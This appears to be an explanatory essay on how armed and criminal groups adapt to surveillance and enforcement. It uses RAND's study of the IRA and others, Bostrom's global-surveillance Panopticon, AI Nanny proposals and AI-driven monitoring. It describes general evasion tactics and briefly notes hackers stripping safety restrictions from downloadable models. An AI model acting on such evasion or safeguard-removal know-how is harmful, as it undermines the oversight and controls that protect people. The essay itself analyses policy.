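# How rebels, hackers and terrorists counter surveillance and enforcement, and what this means for global control regimes

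## How groups respond to being watched and policed

A control regime is the set of rules, monitoring and enforcement that an authority uses to try to prevent a forbidden activity. Examples include customs inspection, nuclear safeguards, counter-terrorism policing and the censorship of a national internet. The people a regime targets usually adapt. Smugglers change their routes, insurgents give up telephones, and hackers break into the databases that police keep on them. A countermeasure is anything a targeted group does to reduce the effect of surveillance or enforcement on it. Evasion is a countermeasure that avoids detection without damaging the surveillance system. Governments have mostly faced countermeasures on the scale of a city or a country. Some writers on catastrophic risk now think that dangerous technologies could one day require a worldwide regime, which would face countermeasures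 on a much larger scale.

### The steps of control

In *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, the legal scholar Colin Scott follows earlier work by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin in reducing any system of control to three parts: a standard, a way of monitoring what happens, and some action that brings conduct back towards the standard. In policing, the monitoring and action divide into five steps: observe, identify, decide, intervene and punish.

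Suppose a government restricts a chemical that farmers need and bomb-makers want. It observes purchases by having shops record their sales, and identifies buyers by matching each sale to a real person. Officials then decide whether that person is a threat, which is hard because nearly every buyer is a farmer. Police intervene by delaying a delivery or visiting the buyer. Finally, a court punishes whoever broke the rule. A failure at any step can undermine the whole process. Even complete sales records don't help if nobody can identify the buyer, or if the police identify him correctly but arrive a week late.

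Preventive policing uses surveillance and interception to stop an act before it happens, so it depends on the first four steps. Punishment comes afterwards and prevents an act only if the person considering it fears being punished.

The same body rarely writes rules, monitors compliance and punishes violations. In most rich countries, Scott notes, legislatures write the rules, a mixture of departments, agencies and private bodies does the monitoring, and only courts can impose formal sanctions. He also cites research that found monitoring incomplete and enforcement patchy even in ordinary economic regulation, where the regulated firms, unlike armed groups, have addresses and file accounts.

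### Who the targets are

Rebels, terrorists, hacktivists and criminals who work for profit differ in what they want and in what they lose if caught.

In *Terrorism and territory*, the social scientist Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca (2009) distinguishes guerrilla movements from terrorist groups by whether they hold territory. Guerrilla movements seize and govern part of a state, usually in jungle or mountains, while terrorist groups live in secret on land their enemy controls. Without territory, terrorist groups tend to have fewer recruits and kill fewer people. The vast majority kill fewer than 1,000, while almost all guerrilla movements kill more. The only terrorist group in Western Europe to pass 1,000 was the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland. Sánchez-Cuenca attributes this to its sanctuary in the Republic of Ireland and its partial control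 of some Catholic districts.

The difference between rebels and terrorists matters in practice for a control regime. Rebels can keep the state's observers out by force, and they risk losing territory and the beginnings of a government. Members of a terrorist cell live within reach of the police, and if they are identified even once, they can be imprisoned or killed. Real organizations mix the two approaches. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State, both examples in *Say Terrorist, Think Insurgent*, have combined terrorism with classic guerrilla tactics.

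Hacktivists break into computer systems for a political purpose. They need skill and an internet connection rather than land or weapons, and they can work from a country whose police have no interest in finding them. Capture usually means prison and the loss of anonymity. Profit-seeking criminals have more money to spend on countermeasures, but they are also the most likely of the four groups to respond to rising costs, because they can switch to another trade or stop once enforcement makes theirs unprofitable.

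Threats of punishment are weakest against people who expect to die. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, reserved suicide attackers for their most important missions. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. To stop such actors, a control regime has to rely on measures other than the threat of punishment.

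### Four responses to a defence

In 2007 the American research organization RAND published *Breaching the Fortress Wall*, by Brian Jackson and eight colleagues. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work. It was about to spend heavily on security technology and wanted to know how terrorists defeat such technology, so that designers could allow for it. The researchers read the open literature and interviewed police, intelligence officers and academics who knew four conflicts at first hand:

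- Palestinian groups, among them Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, against Israeli surveillance and the barrier around the West Bank and Gaza, mainly after 2000.
- Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist network spread over several South-East Asian countries with very uneven defences.
- The Tamil Tigers, and in particular their suicide attacks on political leaders and on military and economic targets.
- The Provisional IRA, over roughly three decades.

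RAND sorted the defences into five classes by their intended effect on the attacker. The groups responded differently to each class.

| Class of defence | What it does | How the groups mostly responded |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering and management | Finds suspects, vehicles and weapons; keeps the databases | Hid, deceived or stayed away; seldom attacked the system, but gained a lot when they did |
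| Preventive action | Disables weapons; cuts off money and materials | Used all four responses described below |
| Denial | Hardens targets and puts guards on them | Got past the guards, changed weapons or chose softer targets |
| Response | Defuses bombs, treats casualties, limits damage | The Provisional IRA was the main group to make a deliberate effort, by overloading or attacking the response teams |
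| Investigation | Gathers evidence after an attack | Changed procedures to leave less evidence; occasionally attacked investigators |

Across all this variety RAND found four basic responses. A group can change its practices, change its technology, avoid the defence, or attack it.

Changing their own practices was often the easiest way for groups to respond. In all four conflicts, the security forces drew up profiles of the typical attacker and looked for people who matched. Every group noticed and sent people who did not match, which made much of what the authorities had spent years learning about attackers useless. RAND judged such changes the most effective response to guarded targets and, in some ways, the least burdensome for the group.

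Changing technology takes more resources. When British forces began to jam the signals that set off its bombs, the Provisional IRA at first could not find out why its weapons were failing. It had to work by trial and error, which took time and effort, but it eventually succeeded. A group with less money or fewer skilled members might have given up.

Avoidance means operating where a defence is absent rather than trying to defeat it. After the police surrounded London's financial district with the cameras and checks that became known as the Ring of Steel, the Provisional IRA staged its later London operations outside the area they covered. This is an example of displacement, the movement of a forbidden activity to another place, time, target or method because of enforcement. The ring made the district safer, as intended. Whether London as a whole was safer depends on how much of the violence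 moved and how much stopped, which the locations of the later attacks do not show.

In the study's crudest example of an attack on a defence, the Provisional IRA badly damaged Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory with a huge bomb in 1992. A subtler attack, on the police's anonymous telephone line for tips from the public, had a wider effect. By the police's own account, 500 of the calls were of value. But the IRA also used the line to accuse innocent people and to draw patrols into ambushes, and one of the group's early leaders later wrote that many soldiers came to mistrust it. This attacked the authorities' confidence in their own information without damaging any equipment. Any system that depends on reports from the public has the same weakness.

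Groups also combined responses. Jemaah Islamiyah, for example, got people across borders partly by deception and partly by crossing where controls were looser. RAND therefore treats the four responses as overlapping.

RAND deliberately left out the groups' attempts to plant informers inside the police and intelligence services. *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe* (2009), by the sociologist Gary Marx, examines how ordinary people resist drug tests, workplace monitoring and similar checks. It lists twelve moves, including collusion with the watchers, flat refusal, disputing an unfavourable result, and turning surveillance back on those who carry it out. None of these fits easily into a scheme built around hostile groups and machines, yet a regime that covered whole populations would meet all of them. Marx also lists four ways the watchers respond: better technology, uncertainty created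 by random or repeated checks, several methods at once, and new rules with new penalties. His title refers to an old trick of using a tack in the shoe to spoil a lie-detector test, which stopped working once examiners told people to take off their shoes. He expects this kind of exchange to go on indefinitely, with neither side gaining a lasting advantage, so he thinks it is a mistake to talk of a "war" that surveillance might finally win.

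### What a countermeasure costs, and to whom

RAND warns that a defence can make a group more dangerous, partly because the police catch careless and untalented members first, leaving a hardened core. A defence may also push a group towards new allies or weapons that nobody knows how to stop. Israeli pressure gave Hamas and other Palestinian groups a reason to seek expertise from Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, and RAND thought the closer ties might matter far beyond the problem that had prompted them.

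Adaptation can also hurt the group that adapts. As Britain strengthened likely targets, the Provisional IRA built bigger bombs, which did more harm to bystanders whose sympathy the group wanted. The Tamil Tigers faced the same choice and decided against larger bombs for that reason. RAND asks designers to work out beforehand how the groups a defence is aimed at will adapt to it, but does not treat the danger of adaptation as a reason to do nothing.

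RAND measures a defence partly by the effort it forces on the attacker, so an expensive system is a poor investment if attackers can defeat it cheaply. Its interviewees' favourite example was a network of street cameras that people could defeat at almost no cost. Adding face recognition would have wasted more money, because the same countermeasure worked against that too. Simple countermeasures also spread easily. A defence works for a while against a group that has to invent its own countermeasure, but it may not work at all against one that can copy simple written instructions. Complicated techniques are harder to pass on. Splinter groups that drew members from the Provisional IRA had trouble reproducing its more advanced weapons, and some went back to simpler ones.

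A defence can still be useful after somebody has found a way round it, because many countermeasures take the group time and effort on every operation. A cell that knows how to avoid leaving evidence still has to do it perfectly each time, and it can do nothing else during the hours it spends checking rooms and vehicles for microphones. RAND calls this a drag on the group. It weighed more on the Provisional IRA's small, isolated cells in England than on the organization in Northern Ireland, which had people to spare. Even there it could be severe. Brendan Hughes, a senior IRA member, said that technology had effectively brought the organization "to a standstill where it could move very, very little", although the IRA had perhaps the widest range of countermeasures of any group in the study.

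RAND advises governments to test a defence with mock attackers before deploying it, to prefer systems they can alter once someone has found a way round them, and to keep alternatives in reserve. It also warns against relying too heavily on machines. Almost everyone the researchers consulted ranked human intelligence, meaning informers and infiltrators, above any technology.

### How far the evidence reaches

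RAND studied only four cases, and chose them partly because the groups had survived and kept operating despite the defences. The sample is useful for collecting countermeasures but a poor guide to how often they succeed, because it leaves out groups that the police broke up in their first year. The researchers acknowledge this bias and defend it on the ground that the main threat to the United States also came from sophisticated groups. Their reliance on public information adds to the bias, since a secret technology that no group ever beat would be unlikely to appear there. The study therefore shows that capable organizations can counter a wide range of defences, but not how often either side fails.

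All four of the study's cases also predate the smartphone and modern AI. Computers already did some of the watching. Cameras around the City of London could pick out a suspect vehicle within four seconds, and databases in Northern Ireland helped the security forces notice when a suspect dropped out of sight. Modern AI can analyse far more kinds of material, which could help the watchers. But those being watched can use the same tools, and we can't tell from the study who gains more.

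Every group in the study could move its activity elsewhere, such as to a neighbouring country, a district without cameras or a bank in a laxer jurisdiction. A regime that covered the whole world would remove that option, though a group could still change its methods, timing or targets, or attack the regime itself. The stakes would also be higher if the regime controlled weapons that could kill millions. Northern Ireland lived through thousands of IRA operations, but such a regime might not be able to tolerate one success.

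There are three views on whether a global control regime could keep working against people who study it and adapt, and whether it would still be worth having if some of them got through. The first, whose main argument comes from Bostrom, is that real-time surveillance of everyone could make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out a forbidden act. The second is that control on that scale defeats itself, because it creates opponents faster than it can catch them, and those it misses learn how to evade it. The third is that a regime can fail to stop some people and still work, if it makes the worst acts rare enough, or delays them long enough, to prevent the disaster it was built to prevent.

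## The case that surveillance can become almost impossible to escape

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees little sign that people have been careful about what they invent.

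### A bomb that anyone could make

Bostrom's main example is a hypothetical he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and atomic bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to build a bomb.

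Bostrom then imagines a government that learns of the danger early. It can ask physicists to keep quiet, but explaining why would spread the secret, and hardly any would be persuaded without an explanation. It can close the physics departments, but the dismissed researchers would wonder why, and some would work it out. It can confiscate glass and batteries, but plenty would remain hidden or lying around. So it ends up relying on informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring to catch people with forbidden materials. Even in the version he calls optimistic, the world loses many cities.

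The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's fuller wording, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

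- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

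Surveillance matters most against those of Bostrom's black balls that make mass destruction easy. Closer policing of citizens would not obviously help with others, such as a new weapon that rewarded whichever state struck first. The more damage one attack can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. If a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could use that year to release a disease that killed billions.

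### Why threats would not be enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people today. A state can tolerate a few thousand people whom prison does not deter, as long as none of them can destroy a city.

Shrinking the group helps less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilization. If the number lies between one and 8,000, and each doubling within that range is equally likely, then halving the group from 8,000 to 4,000 people prevents disaster only in the roughly 8% of cases that require more than 4,000 attackers. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to suggest that halving the group might cut this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

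He also considers partial measures such as secrecy and controls on materials, but secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and controls fail if the materials are already everywhere. He still favours some partial steps, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of their equipment, because they cover some cases and may gain time. But a general defence would have to catch people as they began to prepare an attack, which would require preventive policing far beyond anything that exists now.

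### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose. The system then works in four stages:

1. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers.
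2. AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If the software finds something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer and ask for an explanation or a better view.
4. If doubts remain, the officer can send an inspector, a drone or a rapid-response police unit. The few wearers who refuse to stop after repeated warnings face arrest or another penalty.

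People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it needs investigating.

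This would close most of the gaps in an ordinary control regime. Each tag belongs to a known person, so the system identifies people as it observes them, and officers can intervene while suspicious activity is still under way. Avoidance would also be much harder, because people could not move outside a worldwide system as they can with the Ring of Steel, and anyone who took off a tag would still appear on the tags of everyone nearby.

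Bostrom concedes that encryption makes the future of digital surveillance harder to predict, but he argues that a state powerful enough to observe people physically does not need to break it. The tags would record the keyboard as the sender types a message and the screen as the recipient reads it.

Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not claim that the technology had reached that price in 2019, but he expected cheaper cameras, storage and computing to make the system affordable soon. He also thought it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

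Whether human review is feasible depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person in the world once a year, there would be about 22 million false alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, some 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could clear them. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, the job would take more than 80 million officers.

Bostrom writes that the system's success would also depend on the weapon, in particular on how long an attacker needs to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from permitted activities. Constant video of every farmer would help little if making a bomb looked like mixing fertilizer until the last few minutes. He still thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable share of the scenarios in which destruction becomes easy.

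Every country would have to take part. If a single attack could kill billions, Bostrom argues, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. His scheme therefore needs some form of global governance strong enough to compel unwilling states, which, as far as his argument goes, one dominant superpower could provide.

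### Building the system in advance

Such a system would take many years to build, but states might have only days or hours of warning. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a popular blogger then explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. States could easily take too long to agree on a response, since decades of nuclear talks have produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom suggests that they could develop surveillance and interception capabilities beforehand and keep them on standby, at first using them far less than they could.

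He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He illustrates it by quoting Julian Sanchez on compulsory home cameras that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and any later government that panicked or meant harm could use them.

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to reduce the danger. Several independent parties would each have to give permission before the system could operate. An official would see only the information needed for a legitimate decision, with names and other details removed where possible. Bostrom thinks cryptography and machine learning might make this workable, but leaves open how likely that is in practice. He also argues that building a careful system in calm times could keep a government from rushing into a harsher one during a crisis.

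Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, develops the idea further as "provably beneficial surveillance". He wants very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some institutional, that a system would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is optimistic partly because governments have put little effort into designing surveillance well. They have usually built it with little outside oversight and seldom divided the work among bodies with different motives, so he expects obvious improvements to be available. He does not offer a design, and he urges great reluctance to accept a Panopticon at all. He also describes a possible "Friendly World" in which technologies that pose catastrophic risks are extremely unlikely to appear, which would remove most of Bostrom's reason for building the system.

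Bostrom makes no overall recommendation. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He names some of the dangers of his scheme, including despots who could no longer be overthrown and a world government that never allowed anyone to try an alternative, but leaves others to weigh them. He says little about practical difficulties, and encryption is almost the only countermeasure he discusses. His description of the Panopticon does not consider organizations that spend years studying the tag, as the groups in RAND's study had studied the defences they faced. Yet he would require "virtually perfect reliability" from every state against the worst weapons, and the system would have to maintain it while hackers attacked it and it made new enemies.

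### Giving the task to an AI

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) describes handing most of the work of surveillance and enforcement to an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals, including preventing dangerous technologies and helping to abolish disease and scarcity. They would also give it a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI.

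Goertzel starts from three claims about technology: nobody can realistically stop it, it lets people do more and more damage with less skill and money, and humans are becoming less able to monitor it. He wants time to work out how to create vastly superhuman AI safely, not a permanent ban on new technology. He thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe AI of that kind. A later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent vastly superhuman AI forever.

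When critics asked how the Nanny would notice somebody building a rival, Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison works only while the gap in intelligence lasts, and opponents with capable AI of their own would narrow it. He admits elsewhere that someone might get past the Nanny's defences and build a competitor, and he also admits that nobody can specify its goals perfectly. His entire reply to the worry that people might discover a fatal flaw after switching it on is "Oops." According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems it was meant to give people time to solve.

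In his version, Alexey Turchin tries to avoid that objection by using narrow AI, software that does limited tasks, such as finding connections in enormous databases, and has no general intelligence. His "AI police" would do much of what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots, and would look above all for unauthorized work on superintelligent AI. For the system to cover the whole world, the secret service of a nuclear superpower would first have to gain a decisive advantage over every other state. Turchin does not recommend this plan. He warns that a state that overestimated its advantage could start a world war, and that a corrupt government might use the system for its own profit. He would prefer states to set up a joint body peacefully, but considers this unlikely.

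### How much of the watching AI can now do

Until recently, all these schemes lacked enough people to review what the sensors collected. *AI and Spying* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they contact, from spying, which captures what they say. Phones and payment cards made mass surveillance cheap years ago, but Schneier argues that mass spying stayed rare because somebody still had to listen. Now AI can summarize millions of conversations, sort them by subject and search them long after they took place. He accepts that AI makes mistakes, as human listeners do, but expects it to improve quickly. A government can also run millions of copies of it.

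Such tools would have a large backlog to process. American banks and other firms send the US Treasury about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year, and McKenzie notes in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* (2026) that Treasury staff read almost none of them. Counter-terrorism analysts also struggle to keep up with online discussions, some of which are in languages they don't know. Lowrance and Pfaff, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations*, expect AI to make that monitoring much easier.

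According to the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organization, older video-analysis software could detect only a narrow set of objects and often did so badly. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that intelligence officers can now search footage by describing what they want in ordinary language, such as two men handing over a bag. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," a European official told the newspaper. This capability is close to the second stage of Bostrom's Panopticon, although the report gives no error rates.

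In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI examine the pictures from all of America's roughly 100 million security cameras. He assumed one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens (the units of data by which AI companies charge) per frame. At ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost to about $300 million a year after two years.

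Under the same assumptions, analysing each camera's footage costs about $300 a year, so even a tag with one camera would exceed Bostrom's $140. Another tenfold fall in price would bring that to $30. But checking one frame every ten seconds could miss a lot, and checking one every second would raise the cost back to $300. This rough estimate also leaves out sound, storage, data transmission, the tags themselves and the officers. Even so, if prices keep falling at roughly this rate, the cost will probably reach Bostrom's figure within years rather than decades.

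AI has also made it cheaper to identify people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the identifying details from the accounts of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had openly linked to their professional profiles, then asked AI agents to work out who they were. The agents correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names they gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

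These users had not been hiding, so the test probably overstates how well the agents would do against people who were. The agents identified about 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. A regime that used such tools to decide whom to arrest would also want far fewer mistakes. In separate tests that required 99% of matches to be correct, the researchers' software linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the right professional profile, but matched only 2.8% of accounts across different film forums. Older methods found almost no matches in either test, so the software is a big advance, but it is still far from virtually perfect reliability.

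Combining information from different sources still takes a lot of human work. Employees of leading AI companies, quoted in *i want the deal that the us government got* (2026), thought AI could unite America's scattered personal data in one real-time system, but said the AI needed to do this did not yet exist. Lowrance and Pfaff find a similar gap in counter-terrorism, where existing tools do not combine the signs that appear at different stages of an attack. They recall that on 11 September 2001 a computer system selected ten of the 19 hijackers for extra screening, but the only consequence was that staff did not load their luggage until they had boarded. Nobody put the warnings together and acted on them, so better sensors would not have helped.

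Some AI companies have tried to limit the use of their models for surveillance. Anthropic lost a contract with the US Department of Defense in a dispute over using its models for surveillance of people in the United States, as The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) recounts. OpenAI made a deal with the department, and Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written by a member of OpenAI's staff, describes an explicit understanding that the company's models will not be used for domestic mass surveillance. Dwarkesh doubts that such limits can last, because he expects freely downloadable models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028, and a government would then no longer need any company's permission.

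## The case that control provokes its own defeat

People who think that control defeats itself don't need to find a flaw in Bostrom's sensors. They can grant that every tag works perfectly on its first day and ask what the wearers will do over the next twenty years. Their case rests on four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Bans move forbidden work underground, or to states that refuse to enforce them.
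- Enforcement removes careless evaders and leaves the most capable ones.
- A central system is a single point of failure, so one breakdown or takeover can undo the whole regime.
- Coercion makes enemies of people who would otherwise have left the regime alone.

### How enforcement could backfire

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide variety of tasks. It cites James Hughes, who argues that outlawing a technology only makes it move to other countries. A ban may also give rival countries a reason to speed up, because they can now gain an economic or military lead. The people who obey a ban are often those who least needed stopping. Suppose states banned laser enrichment of uranium, which can serve both power stations and bombs.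 Companies that make reactor fuel would comply, while a government that wanted a bomb would probably carry on.

Work that goes underground needs money and suppliers, and older prohibitions may already have created ways to get them. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, point out that today's surveillance can't stop even something as large as the illegal drug trade. Decades of enforcement have had marginal success and caused a great deal of corruption. The trade has also built secret financial channels that a bioweapons laboratory could use, so banning drugs may make it harder to prevent something much worse. They suggest that a society frightened enough of such laboratories might try legalizing drugs. They name no group that has used the channels this way, so the link to bioweapons is conjecture.

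The claim about capable evaders, which RAND also made, is easy to overstate. Suppose 90 of 100 groups are careless and ten are skilled. If the police break up the 90, the surviving groups are more dangerous on average, but the total danger has fallen because the ten skilled groups were already there. Enforcement makes things worse only if it changes the survivors, for example by driving them towards stronger allies, as Israeli pressure did with Hamas and Hizballah.

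Skilled groups can also make others more dangerous when their methods spread. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It was among the most advanced malicious programs of its time, but once people understood how it worked, attackers who lacked the skill to write it reused it. A control regime that stops all but a few expert evaders may therefore still face many others using those experts' techniques.

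Centralization adds the risk that someone will take over the regime itself or betray it from within. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubt that a small elite could keep powerful AI safe by locking it away. Somebody might subvert the group's leaders, outsiders might seize the technology by force, or a member might defect for money, power or after a quarrel. The same risks apply equally to the headquarters of a worldwide surveillance system.

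One critic of Bostrom argues that such a system could go wrong without any intruder. To never fail, an authority must stay in power, so even honest officials would have a reason to crush dissent and suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen their rivals. A government that has the power to prevent a disaster also may not use it. Many governments could abolish wasteful farm subsidies but keep them because a small, well-organized group benefits, and a world government would face lobbies too.

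Bostrom's structured transparency partly addresses this. Dividing control among several parties protects against one corrupt official, but much less against a fault in software they all share.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey cites a warning from the philosopher Mark Walker, who expects widespread sabotage if mass surveillance violates privacy too much. He suggests that the system could automatically remove private details, such as images of people, and pass on only signs of danger, such as images of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this is impossible to do effectively, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. They also warn that AI developers who consider the rules a nuisance may resist more quietly, by following them to the letter while ignoring their purpose.

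If compulsory tags turned one person in a thousand into a saboteur, the regime would face 8 million of them. Nearly all would want to destroy the tags, not civilization, but they would cause so many broken tags and false alarms that the 8,000 or so members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual could hide among them. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and the calculation matters much less if most people who resent a system put up with it.

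### A ban on human-level AI

Goertzel and Pitt apply several of these ideas to a ban on AGI research. Both were building AGI in an open-source project called OpenCog, so they had a stake in the conclusion.

Goertzel and Pitt begin with the difficulty of defining what a government would ban. AGI specialists had no agreed test for distinguishing AGI from narrow AI, and a dozen of them had recently tried to devise one at a workshop without reaching a definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt ask how intelligent a search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot would have to be before a government should ban it. A ban on all AI would avoid the question, but would take valuable tools away from banks, armies and almost every other part of the economy.

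Small violations would also be hard to stop. If the law allowed hedge funds to use only simple statistical programs, a programmer could quietly substitute something better. If it limited the intelligence of video game characters, hackers worldwide would release illicit versions with smarter ones, and pirate games might develop their own subculture. This example shows that petty evasion would be common, but modifying a game isn't building AGI, so it is not evidence that amateurs could produce the systems a ban was meant to prevent.

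Goertzel and Pitt imagine an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is coming soon. They think no government would give up the benefits of AI because of a speculative danger before then. Afterwards, the benefits would be too obvious to give up, and research would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. A state that broke an agreement would also be hard to catch, because AI research involves nothing like a nuclear test, which other countries can detect from a distance.

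Goertzel and Pitt conclude that a failed ban on AGI research could be "far riskier than no ban". It would slow research somewhat, but would also move it from cooperating developed countries to "rogue nations", which might care less about making AGI safe. Whether this would be worse than no ban depends on how much less careful those countries were and how well everyone else used the extra time, neither of which Goertzel and Pitt estimate. They also see little value in delay, because they expect computers and programming tools to keep improving, so AGI research that started later would move faster and leave people less time to correct mistakes. Someone who expected a ten-year delay to produce much better safety research could accept most of their argument and still want the ban.

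Goertzel himself had drawn a different conclusion a year earlier. He thought that selective bans would become harder to enforce as technology advanced, and doubted that anyone could solve this without an AI Nanny. So someone who accepts that human regulators can't enforce a ban can argue either for giving up on the ban or for building a far more powerful enforcer.

### What has changed since 2012

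Goertzel and Pitt were right about competition. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 was arguably their AGI Sputnik, and since then companies and governments have spent enormous sums on AI. No major power has banned AGI development.

Their problem of definition remains, but regulators can avoid part of it by measuring compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, and applying stricter rules above a certain amount, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses one to help decide which general-purpose models must meet extra safety requirements. An inspector can apply such a rule without deciding whether a chatbot is intelligent. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and as training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less of it.

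Goertzel and Pitt's claim that monitoring would be "next to impossible" has held up worst. Developers now train the most advanced models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide because they need many thousands of specialized chips and as much electricity as a city. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already suggested that advanced research might require investments large enough to detect. They also cite Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing depends on a few expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. Anthony Berglas once proposed limiting the power of computer chips but later decided that this would not work. Today's concentration of chips and data centres makes his proposal look more practical than it did then.

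Monitoring is still very difficult once training ends. A finished model is a set of files that people can copy, steal or publish, and running or modifying it takes much less compute than training it did. Hackers already alter freely downloadable models to remove their safety restrictions. This resembles the pirate games of 2012 much more closely than secret AGI research does. A regime could therefore watch for the training of the largest new models much more easily than it could recall models people already have.

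If a powerful state refused to join a ban, other governments would probably know about the data centres it was building but might not dare to intervene. Goertzel and Pitt's fear of uncooperative states therefore still largely applies. Visibility does remove one incentive to cheat, though. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, expected most states to break an AGI treaty because they could do so in secret. Despite all these difficulties, Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support regulation because they consider an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

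### Watching without a central authority

Peterson and colleagues, of the Foresight Institute in California, agree with Bostrom about the amount of monitoring that some technologies would require. Preventing biological attacks would take roughly as much as a pervasive surveillance state does, they write, because a weapons laboratory can be small and have few staff. They disagree with him about who should do the watching, and compare three arrangements:

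- A government watches everyone from above. They expect this to lead to abuse.
- Citizens watch the government as closely as it watches them, as David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society*. This could restrain officials but would destroy privacy.
- A decentralized network of automatic monitors reveals nothing to any human unless it detects warning signs that everyone agreed on beforehand. This would avoid both problems but be difficult to build.

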